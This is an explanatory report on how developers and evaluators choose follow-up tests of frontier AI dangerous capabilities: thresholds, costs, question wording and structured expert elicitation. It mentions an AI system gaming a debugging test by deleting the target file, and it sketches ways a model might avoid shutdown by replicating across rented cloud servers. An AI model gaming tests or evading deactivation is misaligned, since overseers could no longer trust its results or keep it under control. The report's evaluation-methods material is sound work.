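# Prioritising follow-up tests of frontier AI capabilities when expert judgements disagree

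## The decision, the disagreement and the choice of tests

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, usually a large language model that writes text and computer code, uses software tools and can work for hours on one task. Its abilities emerge from training on very large amounts of data rather than being built in separately, so its developer finds out what a new model can do mostly by trying it. A capability test, also called a capability evaluation, measures whether, or how well, a model can do something. Many are ordinary exams in mathematics or programming. Others test for abilities that could do great damage, such as helping a novice to make a pathogen or breaking into well-defended computer systems.

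After the first round of tests, specialists often disagree about an ability of this second sort, even though they are looking at the same model and the same scores. Whoever is responsible for the model has time and money for only some of the follow-up tests that might settle the disagreement, and must decide which to run.

### Capability tests and who runs them

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the practice of the large developers who belong to the Forum. The quickest tests compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on, say, biology benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring), the developer can usually stop there. If it scores higher, the developer tests it on a bottleneck, an obstacle that specialists believe keeps most people from causing severe harm,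 such as the need for hands-on laboratory skill that novices lack. When a model seems to remove every known bottleneck, the developer may run a threat simulation, in which people work through a long stretch of a harmful project using harmless stand-ins, some with the model and some without. The difference in success between the two groups is the model's uplift. The Forum offers this order as a rough guide, and in practice developers often run several kinds of test at once.

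Developers do most of this work themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model, reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house and that outside testers' findings also informed the decision to release it. To let the outside evaluator METR (2026) assess GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version and access to the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

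Governments also test AI models, through bodies such as the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's May 2026 notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

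### What hangs on the results

Several developers have published safety frameworks that name, in advance, capabilities they would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. A capability threshold is the level at which a model counts as having such a capability. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of research on tests of AI capabilities, calls the resulting promises if-then commitments. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer takes a stated action, such as tightening security or pausing the training of stronger models. People with very different forecasts for AI can sign the same commitment because it requires no action until the capability appears, but they may still disagree about whether it has appeared.

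Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to produce a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the few specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic admits that it cannot say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and it treats Mythos 5.1 as though it does. It therefore applies automatic filters to the model's conversations, controls who may be exempt from them, and protects the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, from theft. The company concluded that the model falls short of CB-2 but still restricted access to some of its biology capabilities.

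OpenAI's framework counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that, based on preliminary test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. Before it knew whether Astra met the threshold, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began to monitor every use of it as an autonomous agent, and planned further tests with government agencies and safety organisations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September additional evidence had persuaded the company that Astra did meet the threshold. The company had meanwhile delayed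 parts of the model's development and its release to strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September. The disputed capability also affected who could use the model for advanced cyber work.

Release gets most of the attention, and some evaluators think it gets too much. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public deployment is no longer the barrier that matters for harm. Evaluators who agree want outside tests during training, because they think a result that arrives the week before launch comes too late to inform some decisions.

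### Why developers consult experts

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer show which is stronger. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, and OpenAI also feared contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Anthropic had a similar problem with a test of online influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that would have indicated a higher level of concern, but the test appeared saturated and the people to be persuaded were simulated, so Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive.

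CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, points out that safe tests cannot and should not reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. Testers use proxies instead, and two proxies for the same danger can give very different impressions. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a sequence of steps. The findings are compatible, since the first study measured writing and the second measured laboratory work. How much either should worry a developer depends on where the real obstacle lies and how much better the newest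 model is than the ones in the trial, which the test scores do not show.

So developers ask people who know the field. OpenAI supplements its own tests by having specialists probe a model directly and report their findings in structured surveys. Anthropic had a panel rate Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists gave the model a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Their average would be 2, a score none of them gave. Very few experts took part, and each rated a scenario they had developed with the model, so part of the gap may come from what they asked it to do. Still, the panel gave Anthropic conflicting answers about how much the model helps with chemistry.

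This disagreement will probably persist. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the speed of technical change. A developer may well release its next model before specialists agree about the current one.

### Why some disputes go untested

Computing time alone can be expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running nine models through nine benchmarks for AI agents at about $40,000. Doing every run eight times, to get statistically credible scores, would raise this to roughly $320,000. Repetition matters because agents perform inconsistently. On one benchmark, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. A single evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent tries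 to replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. Limiting computing saves money, but results published by AISI suggest that tests with modest limits understate what models can do in cyber tasks. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars per year.

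These sums are small for a company that spends $50 million or more on training a model. They are a much greater burden for universities, government institutes and journalists, who now run out of money before they reach their technical limits. Some tests also need things that cost more than computing. One evaluator told Axios that to test responsibly whether a model can exploit serious, unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

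Specialists are scarcer than money. For one exercise, Anthropic paired five PhD biologists with experts in using language models, gave the teams 16 hours, and needed independent experts to grade their plans. For a test on designing RNA sequences, it could compare the model with 57 skilled people only because a partner company had been collecting their results since 2018. Full threat simulations take so many resources that the Frontier Model Forum doubts whether developers can run them for every model, and it suggests periodic studies of the risk from AI models in general instead.

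The time available also limits the choice of tests. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long outside evaluators had with each model. METR had three weeks for GPT-5 and two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both in 2025. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The Forum estimates that automated comparisons take days and that a bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early findings need a closer look. Eight days might be enough for one careful bottleneck assessment, but not for a laboratory trial with 153 people.

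Anthropic states in its system card that it may skip uplift trials and other laborious work for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. By the same reasoning, if every possible result of a test would lead to the same decision, the money is better spent elsewhere.

### From a dispute to a test

The organiser first writes a question precise enough to answer with a test, then collects probabilities from several experts through structured expert elicitation, a fixed method that limits bias and leaves a record. Where the answers differ, the organiser looks for the crux, the narrower question whose answer would change someone's mind, and then pools the experts' probabilities into one. The next step is to assess how likely each available test is to miss a capability that is there or report one that is not, and to calculate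 how much its result could be expected to improve the decision. After subtracting costs, the organiser chooses the test or set of tests with the greatest expected benefit. Finally, the organiser records the judgements, the choice and the outcome, so that other people can check the reasoning and the organiser can later see which experts were right.

### A running example

A developer has a finished model and must choose its safeguards. Releasing it with ordinary safeguards leads to a loss of 100 if the model has a certain dangerous capability, and no loss if it does not. Strict safeguards lead to a loss of 10 in either case, because they turn away legitimate users and take work to maintain. For simplicity, we assume they prevent the harm completely. The unit could be a million dollars or anything else, as long as it is the same for all losses. In practice, it is difficult to put a catastrophe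 on such a scale, and two developers could reasonably choose different figures.

Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability. The expected loss, meaning the average over the two possibilities weighted by their probabilities, is then:

- with ordinary safeguards, 100 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 100*p*
- with strict safeguards, 10

The two options have equal expected losses when 100*p* = 10, so the action threshold, the probability at which the better decision changes, is 0.10. At a probability of 0.05, ordinary safeguards have an expected loss of 5 and are the better choice. At 0.40 their expected loss is 40, so the developer should accept the loss of 10 from taking the precaution. In general, the action threshold is the loss from taking the precaution divided by the loss it prevents, so if the precaution prevented a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 0.01.

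A capability threshold specifies what a model must be able to do, while the action threshold specifies how probable it must be that the model can do it before the developer takes precautions. The action threshold is low when the harm is much larger than the burden of preventing it, so it can make sense to act on "cannot rule out", as OpenAI did with Astra, or to treat a model as having CB-1 capabilities without being sure.

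Now suppose that the developer faces three such questions about the same model. Each concerns a different capability with its own safeguards, and the losses and costs are the same for all three. Five experts have given their probabilities that the capability is present:

| Question | The five experts' probabilities | Gap between lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.38 |
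| 2 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.4 |

There is one test for each of the three questions. Each test has a sensitivity of 0.8 (the chance of detecting the capability if the model has it) and a specificity of 0.9 (the chance of reporting no capability if the model lacks it). Each costs 2, in the same units as the losses. If there were time for only one test, which question would you choose?

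## Turning a disputed capability into a question a test can answer

The probabilities in the running example's table are comparable only if all five experts were answering the same question. On question 1, one expert gave 0.02 and another gave 0.40. They may disagree about what the model can do. But they could also agree completely about that, if the first was imagining a model that carries out an attack alone and the second was imagining a skilled person who uses the model as an assistant.

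The Forecasting Research Institute had this problem in a project that brought together people with very different views of the risk from AI. One question was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar project would conclude that the best models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being deactivated "in the wild". The median forecast was 25% among participants worried about AI and 1% among sceptics. After the results came out, a reader asked what the last criterion, avoiding deactivation, meant. It might only require a model to rent servers from several cloud companies, using different payment methods, so that new copies start whenever someone shuts one down. Or it might require the model to break into secure private computing clusters and keep running there, which the reader thought was much harder than the other criteria and would take a team of human engineers.

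The participants gave one probability for the whole question, so their answers do not show how much of the gap comes from the wording. But wording alone could produce a large gap. Suppose two experts agree that the chance is 0.30 on the easier reading and 0.02 on the harder one. If each has a different reading in mind, they will report 0.30 and 0.02, on opposite sides of the running example's action threshold of 0.10. The organiser might then pay for a test when adding a sentence to the question would have resolved the disagreement.

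Ambiguity can also hide a disagreement. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that thresholds should be "future-proof" averaged 1.47, one of the highest scores in the survey. The team acknowledges that the word could mean that a threshold should survive technological change or that it should be updated often. These requirements are nearly opposite, but supporters of either could agree with the statement.

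### Starting from the decision

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, propose an order of steps for designing safety tests, which also works for phrasing the question. They start with the decision the test should inform, then ask who could cause harm and how, then which abilities would make a critical difference to that person. They then set the level at which the model becomes dangerous. The order comes from their practice at Pattern Labs, a company that designs such tests, and they have not checked by experiment whether it leads to better ones.

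In Gekker and colleagues' worked example, a decision-maker must decide whether to let an AI system be deployed, and worries that it could help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The decision covers one country and the next year. Limiting it to one country saves work, because a country without nuclear plants needs no scenario about an attack on one. The decision-maker then narrows the threat to insiders, the developers who work at the infrastructure. Insiders can already program and already know something about the network, so help with either adds little. They are more likely to need help with lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to more important ones on the same network. Gekker and colleagues therefore set the threshold at a 10% success rate in writing code that moves through the network and causes damage, such as wiping a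 server.

Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be convenient to measure and to correspond closely to the threat. It should also be easy to resolve, meaning that experts who look at the results will agree whether the model has crossed it. They would much rather experts argue about the definition at the design stage, because once the results are in, everyone can see which definition favours their side.

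Before anyone runs the test, the organiser should also write down what will happen after each result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI evaluations, asks for the decisions that the results will inform and the outcomes that would trigger particular actions. For question 1 in the running example, the note might be:

- The test finds the capability: strict safeguards.
- The test does not find it: ordinary safeguards.
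- The test breaks down or the result is unclear: strict safeguards until someone has repeated it.

It is easy to forget the last line, but unclear results are common enough. Anthropic's test of online influence campaigns produced one.

If every possible result would lead to the same action, the organiser should drop the question. For example, Anthropic's precautions for CB-1 are already in place, so another test of that threshold would matter to the choice of safeguards only if some result might lead the company to change them. Other questions drop out, at least for now, because no available test could answer them. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) recommends recording which questions testers can answer on a computer, which require observing the system in real use, and where some ambiguity may remain.

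### What the wording has to settle

The question should specify the model version, the user, the tools, the effort allowed and the level of success. If it leaves these out, experts will probably fill them in differently.

The right version of the question often depends on the decision. In the running example, the developer is choosing safeguards, so the question should be about the model without them, because a model that refuses to discuss an attack may still be able to help with one. Choosing which tools to allow is harder. Gekker and colleagues point out that a test without internet access does not represent most real attackers, who have it. But a model with internet access may find a published solution, in which case the test doesn't show whether it could have discovered the flaw itself. The organiser has to work out whether the decision depends on what the model can do with internet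 access or on what it can discover without it.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that how hard testers should try to get the model to succeed depends on the threat. If the threat is misuse, testers need to get at least as much out of the model as an attacker could, and they can give themselves an advantage, such as training the model further in ways the public cannot. If the threat is a model that causes harm on its own, there is no human attacker to set the standard, so testers would have to get close to the limit of what the model can do.

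Two experts could both predict that a model will succeed 10% of the time and still disagree about whether it has the capability, because they require different success rates. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. A model whose code wipes the server 10% of the time lacks the capability on that account but has it by Gekker and colleagues' threshold.

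The low figure makes sense if the attacker can keep trying. With 20 independent attempts and a 10% chance on each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the attacker may get only one attempt, and the chance stays at 10%. So the question needs to specify the number of attempts as well as the success rate.

The test also needs to exclude successes that don't demonstrate the capability. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task that scored an AI system on whether its output matched the contents of a file. The system deleted the file, produced no output and received a nearly perfect score.

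### Rewriting a vague claim

Take the claim that "the model can meaningfully help attackers". An expert could accept or reject this without knowing much about the model, because "meaningfully" might mean saving an attacker an hour or making a new kind of attack possible. A first rewrite, which borrows the insider from Gekker and colleagues' example, names the attacker, the target and the difficult step:

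> A software developer who works at a water company and has no security training could use the model to get from an office computer to the server that controls the pumps.

Experts no longer have to wonder whether the question covers foreign intelligence services or fraudulent emails. They can still differ over how long the developer has, which version of the model is available, and whether the attack counts if the company notices it. A second rewrite deals with those points:

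> Given the final model with its safeguards removed, a standard coding tool and internet access, such a developer could reach the control server in a replica of the network within five working days, without setting off the security software that water companies now use.

This leaves the word "could". One expert might answer yes because the most talented developer in a hundred would manage it, while another might answer no because most would fail. Some developers might also manage it without the model, in which case the model has not helped them. The third version therefore adds a comparison and a number:

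> If a very large number of such developers each made one attempt under these conditions, half with the model and half without any AI model, the success rate would be at least 10 percentage points higher in the group with the model.

The figures here are invented, and a real decision-maker would have to choose their own. But experts who accept this wording should agree on what counts as a yes, even if one thinks the probability of a yes is 0.05 and another thinks it is 0.40.

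The words "a very large number" keep the question separate from the actual trial. The organiser may be able to afford a trial with only 40 people, which can easily give the wrong answer by chance. The experts should give their probability that the claim is true, and the organiser can allow for the trial's errors separately.

An easy way to check the wording is to invent a few results and ask each expert separately whether each result answers the question yes or no. Suppose the group with the model scores 12 points higher, but several of its successes used a flaw in the replica that no real water company has. If the experts disagree about this case, the question needs another sentence to cover it.

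Each rewrite that makes the question more precise also narrows it, so a "no" rules out less. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure on a stand-in task is good evidence of safety only if nobody could do the dangerous thing without succeeding at the stand-in. A model that fails to get an insider across the network might still help an outsider trick an employee into revealing a password. The organiser is assuming that the insider's route is the one that matters, and should write that assumption beside the question so the experts can challenge it.

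### Disagreements about facts and about values

Experts who agree on the wording may still disagree about the facts and give different probabilities, in which case a test may help. They may also give the same probability but recommend different actions. Suppose two advisers both put the probability of a dangerous capability at 0.05. One accepts the running example's action threshold of 0.10 and recommends ordinary safeguards. The other counts the harm as ten times greater, which lowers the threshold to 0.01, and so recommends strict safeguards.

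Part of their dispute may be factual, such as how many people an attack would injure. Whoever is accountable for the release has to decide how much inconvenience to legitimate users is worth accepting to prevent those injuries, which is a question of values. A test could make the dispute irrelevant by moving both advisers' estimates above 0.10 or below 0.01, but it could not show which threshold is right. It also could not settle whether a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, private-sector respondents agreed much less strongly than the others that companies should do this, averaging 0.5 against 1.33.

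In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of disagreement in a much broader study. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks, ranging from loss of privacy to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Apart from a question about their main concerns, the experts rated only risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts.

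To rate severity, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organisations and governments added no further protections against AI risks, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For dangerous capabilities it was 21.5%, falling to 12% if organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. With those efforts, four other risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. These figures may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and the team cites research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters did.

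The experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. They considered AI users and the affected public most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The team counted a rating as consensus when at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were equal to it. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

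Saeri and colleagues consider the disagreement about vulnerability largely factual, because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to a risk. They consider the disagreement about responsibility largely normative, or about what ought to be the case. For example, whether companies that supply computing power should answer for harm from interactions between several AI systems depends partly on how much blame one assigns to distant causes, which more data would not decide.

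This division is the team's interpretation, and the survey's wording makes it less clear-cut. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, the experts used a definition of responsibility that combines an actor's obligation to lead, its skills and resources, and how far it contributes to the harm. Only the obligation is plainly a matter of values. The experts gave a single rating for all three, so two experts who agreed on every part could still give different ratings if they weighed the parts differently.

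The experts' typical estimates of severity were similar. They disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities that have no historical record. This matters for choosing tests because two experts who agree about the most likely outcome can still fall on opposite sides of a low action threshold. Some of the disagreement may again come from the wording of the scale. Its severe level ended at $10 billion and its catastrophic level began at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither.

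The team suggests that adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, might resolve some of the disagreements that the Delphi rounds could not. The Forecasting Research Institute's project was one such attempt. The method may work better on disputes about what an existing model can do, where the two sides can agree on a test and see the result within weeks, than on disputes about the next five years.

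## Collecting the experts' judgements

Once the wording is fixed, the organiser needs people to answer the question and a procedure for asking them. The procedure matters because people influence each other's answers. If five colleagues discuss question 1 of the running example and the most senior one speaks first, they may all settle near 0.05, including one who would have written 0.40 in private. The organiser would then miss the disagreement.

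### Whom to invite

A panel judging whether a model could help an insider attack a water company, for example, needs people who know how such attacks succeed, people who know what current models can do, and people who are practised at expressing what they know as probabilities. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, similarly distinguish between knowing a subject, adapting that knowledge to a new situation, and expressing the knowledge and its limits in numbers. Few people are good at all of this, so the organiser usually has to recruit different people for different skills.

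Reputation is a poor guide to who will be accurate. Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people to forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of coral-eating starfish on one reef, and later checked 13 of the forecasts against measurements. Years of experience, self-rated expertise and type of employer did not predict accuracy, and colleagues had not recommended any of the most accurate participants. Participants gave ranges meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. The typical woman's ranges, which were slightly wider, did so 81% of the time, and the typical man's 61%. But when asked to name experts, participants recommended 85 men and 37 women.

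All of these people knew enough to understand the questions, so the result doesn't mean that anyone can judge an attack on a computer network. But it suggests that the organiser should require only modest knowledge and then look for variety, instead of inviting the most eminent experts. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) recommends varying the panel's knowledge, experience, age and gender, in the hope that its members will also think differently.

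Independence is harder to arrange, because the people who know the model best usually work for its developer. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) warns that people tend to overestimate the chance of the outcome they want, even when they have no formal conflict of interest. One solution is to consult the developer's engineers without asking them for probabilities. Hanea and colleagues advise the team that runs the process to include a subject expert who helps write the questions but doesn't answer them. An engineer in that role could explain how the testers set up the model's tools and leave the estimates to outsiders.

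Many of the experts the organiser invites will not take part. Baret, Révai and colleagues report that the OECD asked 170 experienced computer scientists to rate AI on a school science test. Only 44 replied to the first message, and 18 completed the survey. The OECD had randomly offered them different incentives, and more than half of those offered €800 finished, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered co-authorship of a report. People in industry were often uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy, which would be an even bigger obstacle if the questions concerned a competitor's unreleased model.

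### How many experts

According to Hanea and colleagues, simulations and experiments suggest that five to 12 experts are enough for a fairly stable average. With fewer than five, one unusual answer can change the result a lot, and after 12 each new person adds little. In the reef study, groups of five to nine did as well, on average, as the combined group of all 58 people who completed both rounds. But 18 of the original 76 dropped out between rounds, so Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting 10 to 12 people per group.

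These findings concern the accuracy of an average. To choose tests, the organiser also needs to know which serious minority views exist, and a small panel can easily miss one. If one expert in ten holds a view, a randomly chosen panel of five has a 59% chance of including nobody who holds it (0.9⁵). Even with 12 experts, the chance is 28%. Looking for people who are known to disagree takes less effort than enlarging the panel until one turns up, but the panel's average then no longer represents the profession.

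### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts on AI risks using the Delphi method, a series of anonymous rounds that the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. All the experts start from the same briefing, and after each round a facilitator circulates a summary that includes the arguments behind unusually high and low answers. The rounds may continue until the answers stop changing or reach a chosen level of agreement, which has ranged from 51% to 80% across studies. The experts never learn who said what, so nobody has to contradict a famous colleague, but they also can't question each other directly. The process is also slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) puts the usual time for three rounds at three to four months.

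IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) describes the steps. The experts first investigate the question, ask what it means and privately write down their estimates. The facilitator then shows them everyone's answers without names and leads a discussion, in which people explain their reasoning and clear up different readings of the question. Next, each expert privately gives a second estimate. Finally, an analyst combines these by a formula, so the experts don't have to agree.

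When the answer is a quantity, each expert answers four questions about it. Suppose the organiser wants to know how much a model would raise the success rate of the insiders in the water company example, in percentage points:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the increase could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true figure lies between your lowest and your highest?

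Experts give the extremes before their best guess because people who begin with a best guess tend to anchor on it, choosing a range that stays too close to it. Starting with the extremes makes them think about how the answer could be very low or very high.

The experts choose their own confidence levels, so the analyst has to put their ranges on a common scale before comparing them. Suppose an expert answers 4, 22, 12 and 60%. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60:

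- lower end: 12 − (12 − 4) × 80/60 ≈ 1.3
- upper end: 12 + (22 − 12) × 80/60 ≈ 25.3

The expert sees the wider range and can change it if it looks wrong. A reason for getting the 80% range indirectly is an earlier experiment, cited by Hemming and colleagues, in which people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and the analyst did the conversion.

Each question in the running example asks instead for the probability that a single claim is true. Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth part for such questions because people find it difficult to say how confident they are in their own probability. An expert on question 1 might give 0.01 as the lowest, 0.15 as the highest and 0.05 as the best guess. Hanea and colleagues recommend using only the best guess in later calculations. They see the other two numbers as a way to make the expert think harder, but admit that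 researchers have not tested this benefit enough.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) also begins with private estimates, but ends with an agreement. The facilitator first helps each expert express a probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is. For example, the expert might place 20 chips, each worth 5%, into bins that cover the possible values. The group then meets, preferably in person, and the facilitator discusses their differences with them and tries to get everyone to accept one distribution. If they can't agree, the facilitator asks them how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views.

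| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous summaries, passed on by a facilitator | Discussion between two private estimates | Discussion after private estimates, preferably in person |
| Final result | Revised individual estimates, often close together | Revised individual estimates, combined by a formula | One distribution for the whole group |
| Main drawback for choosing tests | Slow, with no direct questioning | Group members can still influence each other | Disagreement may disappear from the result |

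Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to show which protocol gives the most accurate answers, so the choice has to depend on the purpose. Soares and colleagues, who write for people making decisions about healthcare, suggest that SHELF may suit topics with very little evidence, where experts need to learn from each other. When the purpose is to decide on further research, as it is here, they advise caution about methods that aim for consensus, because these can suppress differences between experts. For example, a group that had to agree on question 1 might settle on 0.08, and the organiser would never learn that one member had started at 0.40.

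IDEA is therefore the best fit of the three, provided the organiser keeps the answers from both rounds. But the guide allows two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks for the estimates. SecureBio had only eight days with GPT-5.5. An organiser with so little time would have to recruit the panel and draft the questions before getting access to the model, then hold the discussion in a single workshop.

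### Whether discussion helps

The reef study is one of the better tests of this. After the first round, each group spent ten days discussing its answers by email. Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. The groups gained less, and when a group's average moved, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the true value for nine of the 13 questions before the discussion and ten after it.

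Some of the improvement came from correcting misunderstandings. Two questions were ambiguous even though the agencies that collect the data had checked them. On the starfish question, one participant realised that an estimate of 60 should have been 0.6. The true value was 0.14. The study had no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the answers rather than from discussing them.

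The facilitator should also be wary of deferring to the person who sounds most certain. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, a study that used IDEA to forecast whether published findings would replicate, cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average. It is safer to ask the people with the highest and lowest answers for their reasons, then let everyone revise their answers in private.

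### A workshop on AI and malware

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used IDEA to investigate what a model's score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, implies about real attacks. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each exercise, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers chose five exercises with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours.

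The experts considered a scenario in which a criminal gang had tricked its way into a large company's systems and needed working malware. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated that the gang would have a 25% chance of success at this step without AI. For each exercise, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success if it had a model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder. They spent seven and a half minutes reading and making a first estimate, five minutes discussing, and two and a half minutes revising.

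Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted, nine came and seven stayed for the whole two hours. The team then discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question. The remaining experts put the gang's chance at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

Much of that wide range comes from a split between the two discussion groups. Members of Group A thought that many gangs lack technical skill, so a model that solves difficult exercises would help them a lot. Members of Group B replied that real malware involves many connected problems, unlike a self-contained exercise, and that few criminals know how to get the best results from a model. The groups disagreed about what the benchmark results imply about crime, so another hacking benchmark of the same kind would not have settled the disagreement.

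In the fourth exercise, discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from about 18 percentage points to 25. The three people left in Group A began with 40%, 55% and 60%, and ended with 55%, 60% and 60%. The two people left in Group B began with 32% and 35%, and both ended with 33%. If all five had been in one group, they might have settled somewhere in the middle, or one side might have won the others over. Five people are too few to show which is more likely, but an organiser who runs two separate groups can at least see whether they reach the same answer.

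The published answers also show why experts should write down their reasons. One member of Group B gave 75% for the easiest exercise and lowered this to 30% after the discussion, without recording why. A colleague may have corrected a misreading, or the expert may have felt embarrassed to defend 75% in front of the others. Several experts asked how good the company's defences were, how much time the gang had, and whether the model could solve an exercise every time or only once. Murray and colleagues concluded that the scenario needed more detail.

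Two features of the design may have biased the answers. The exercises came in order of difficulty, and some participants said they felt drawn to raise their estimate each time. Everyone also saw the 25% figure before answering, and several first estimates for the easiest exercise were within a few points of it. To avoid this effect, the IDEA guide suggests withholding background information until after the first round. Organisers can't always do that, because experts may need a baseline or a test result to answer at all, but they can shuffle the questions.

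### The OECD's attempt to rate AI

The OECD spent several years trying to turn expert opinion into a regular measure of what AI can do. In 2016 it brought computer scientists together for two days to judge whether AI could answer questions from its test of adults' literacy and numeracy. It asked them to answer yes, no or maybe, assuming a development team with one year and $1 million.

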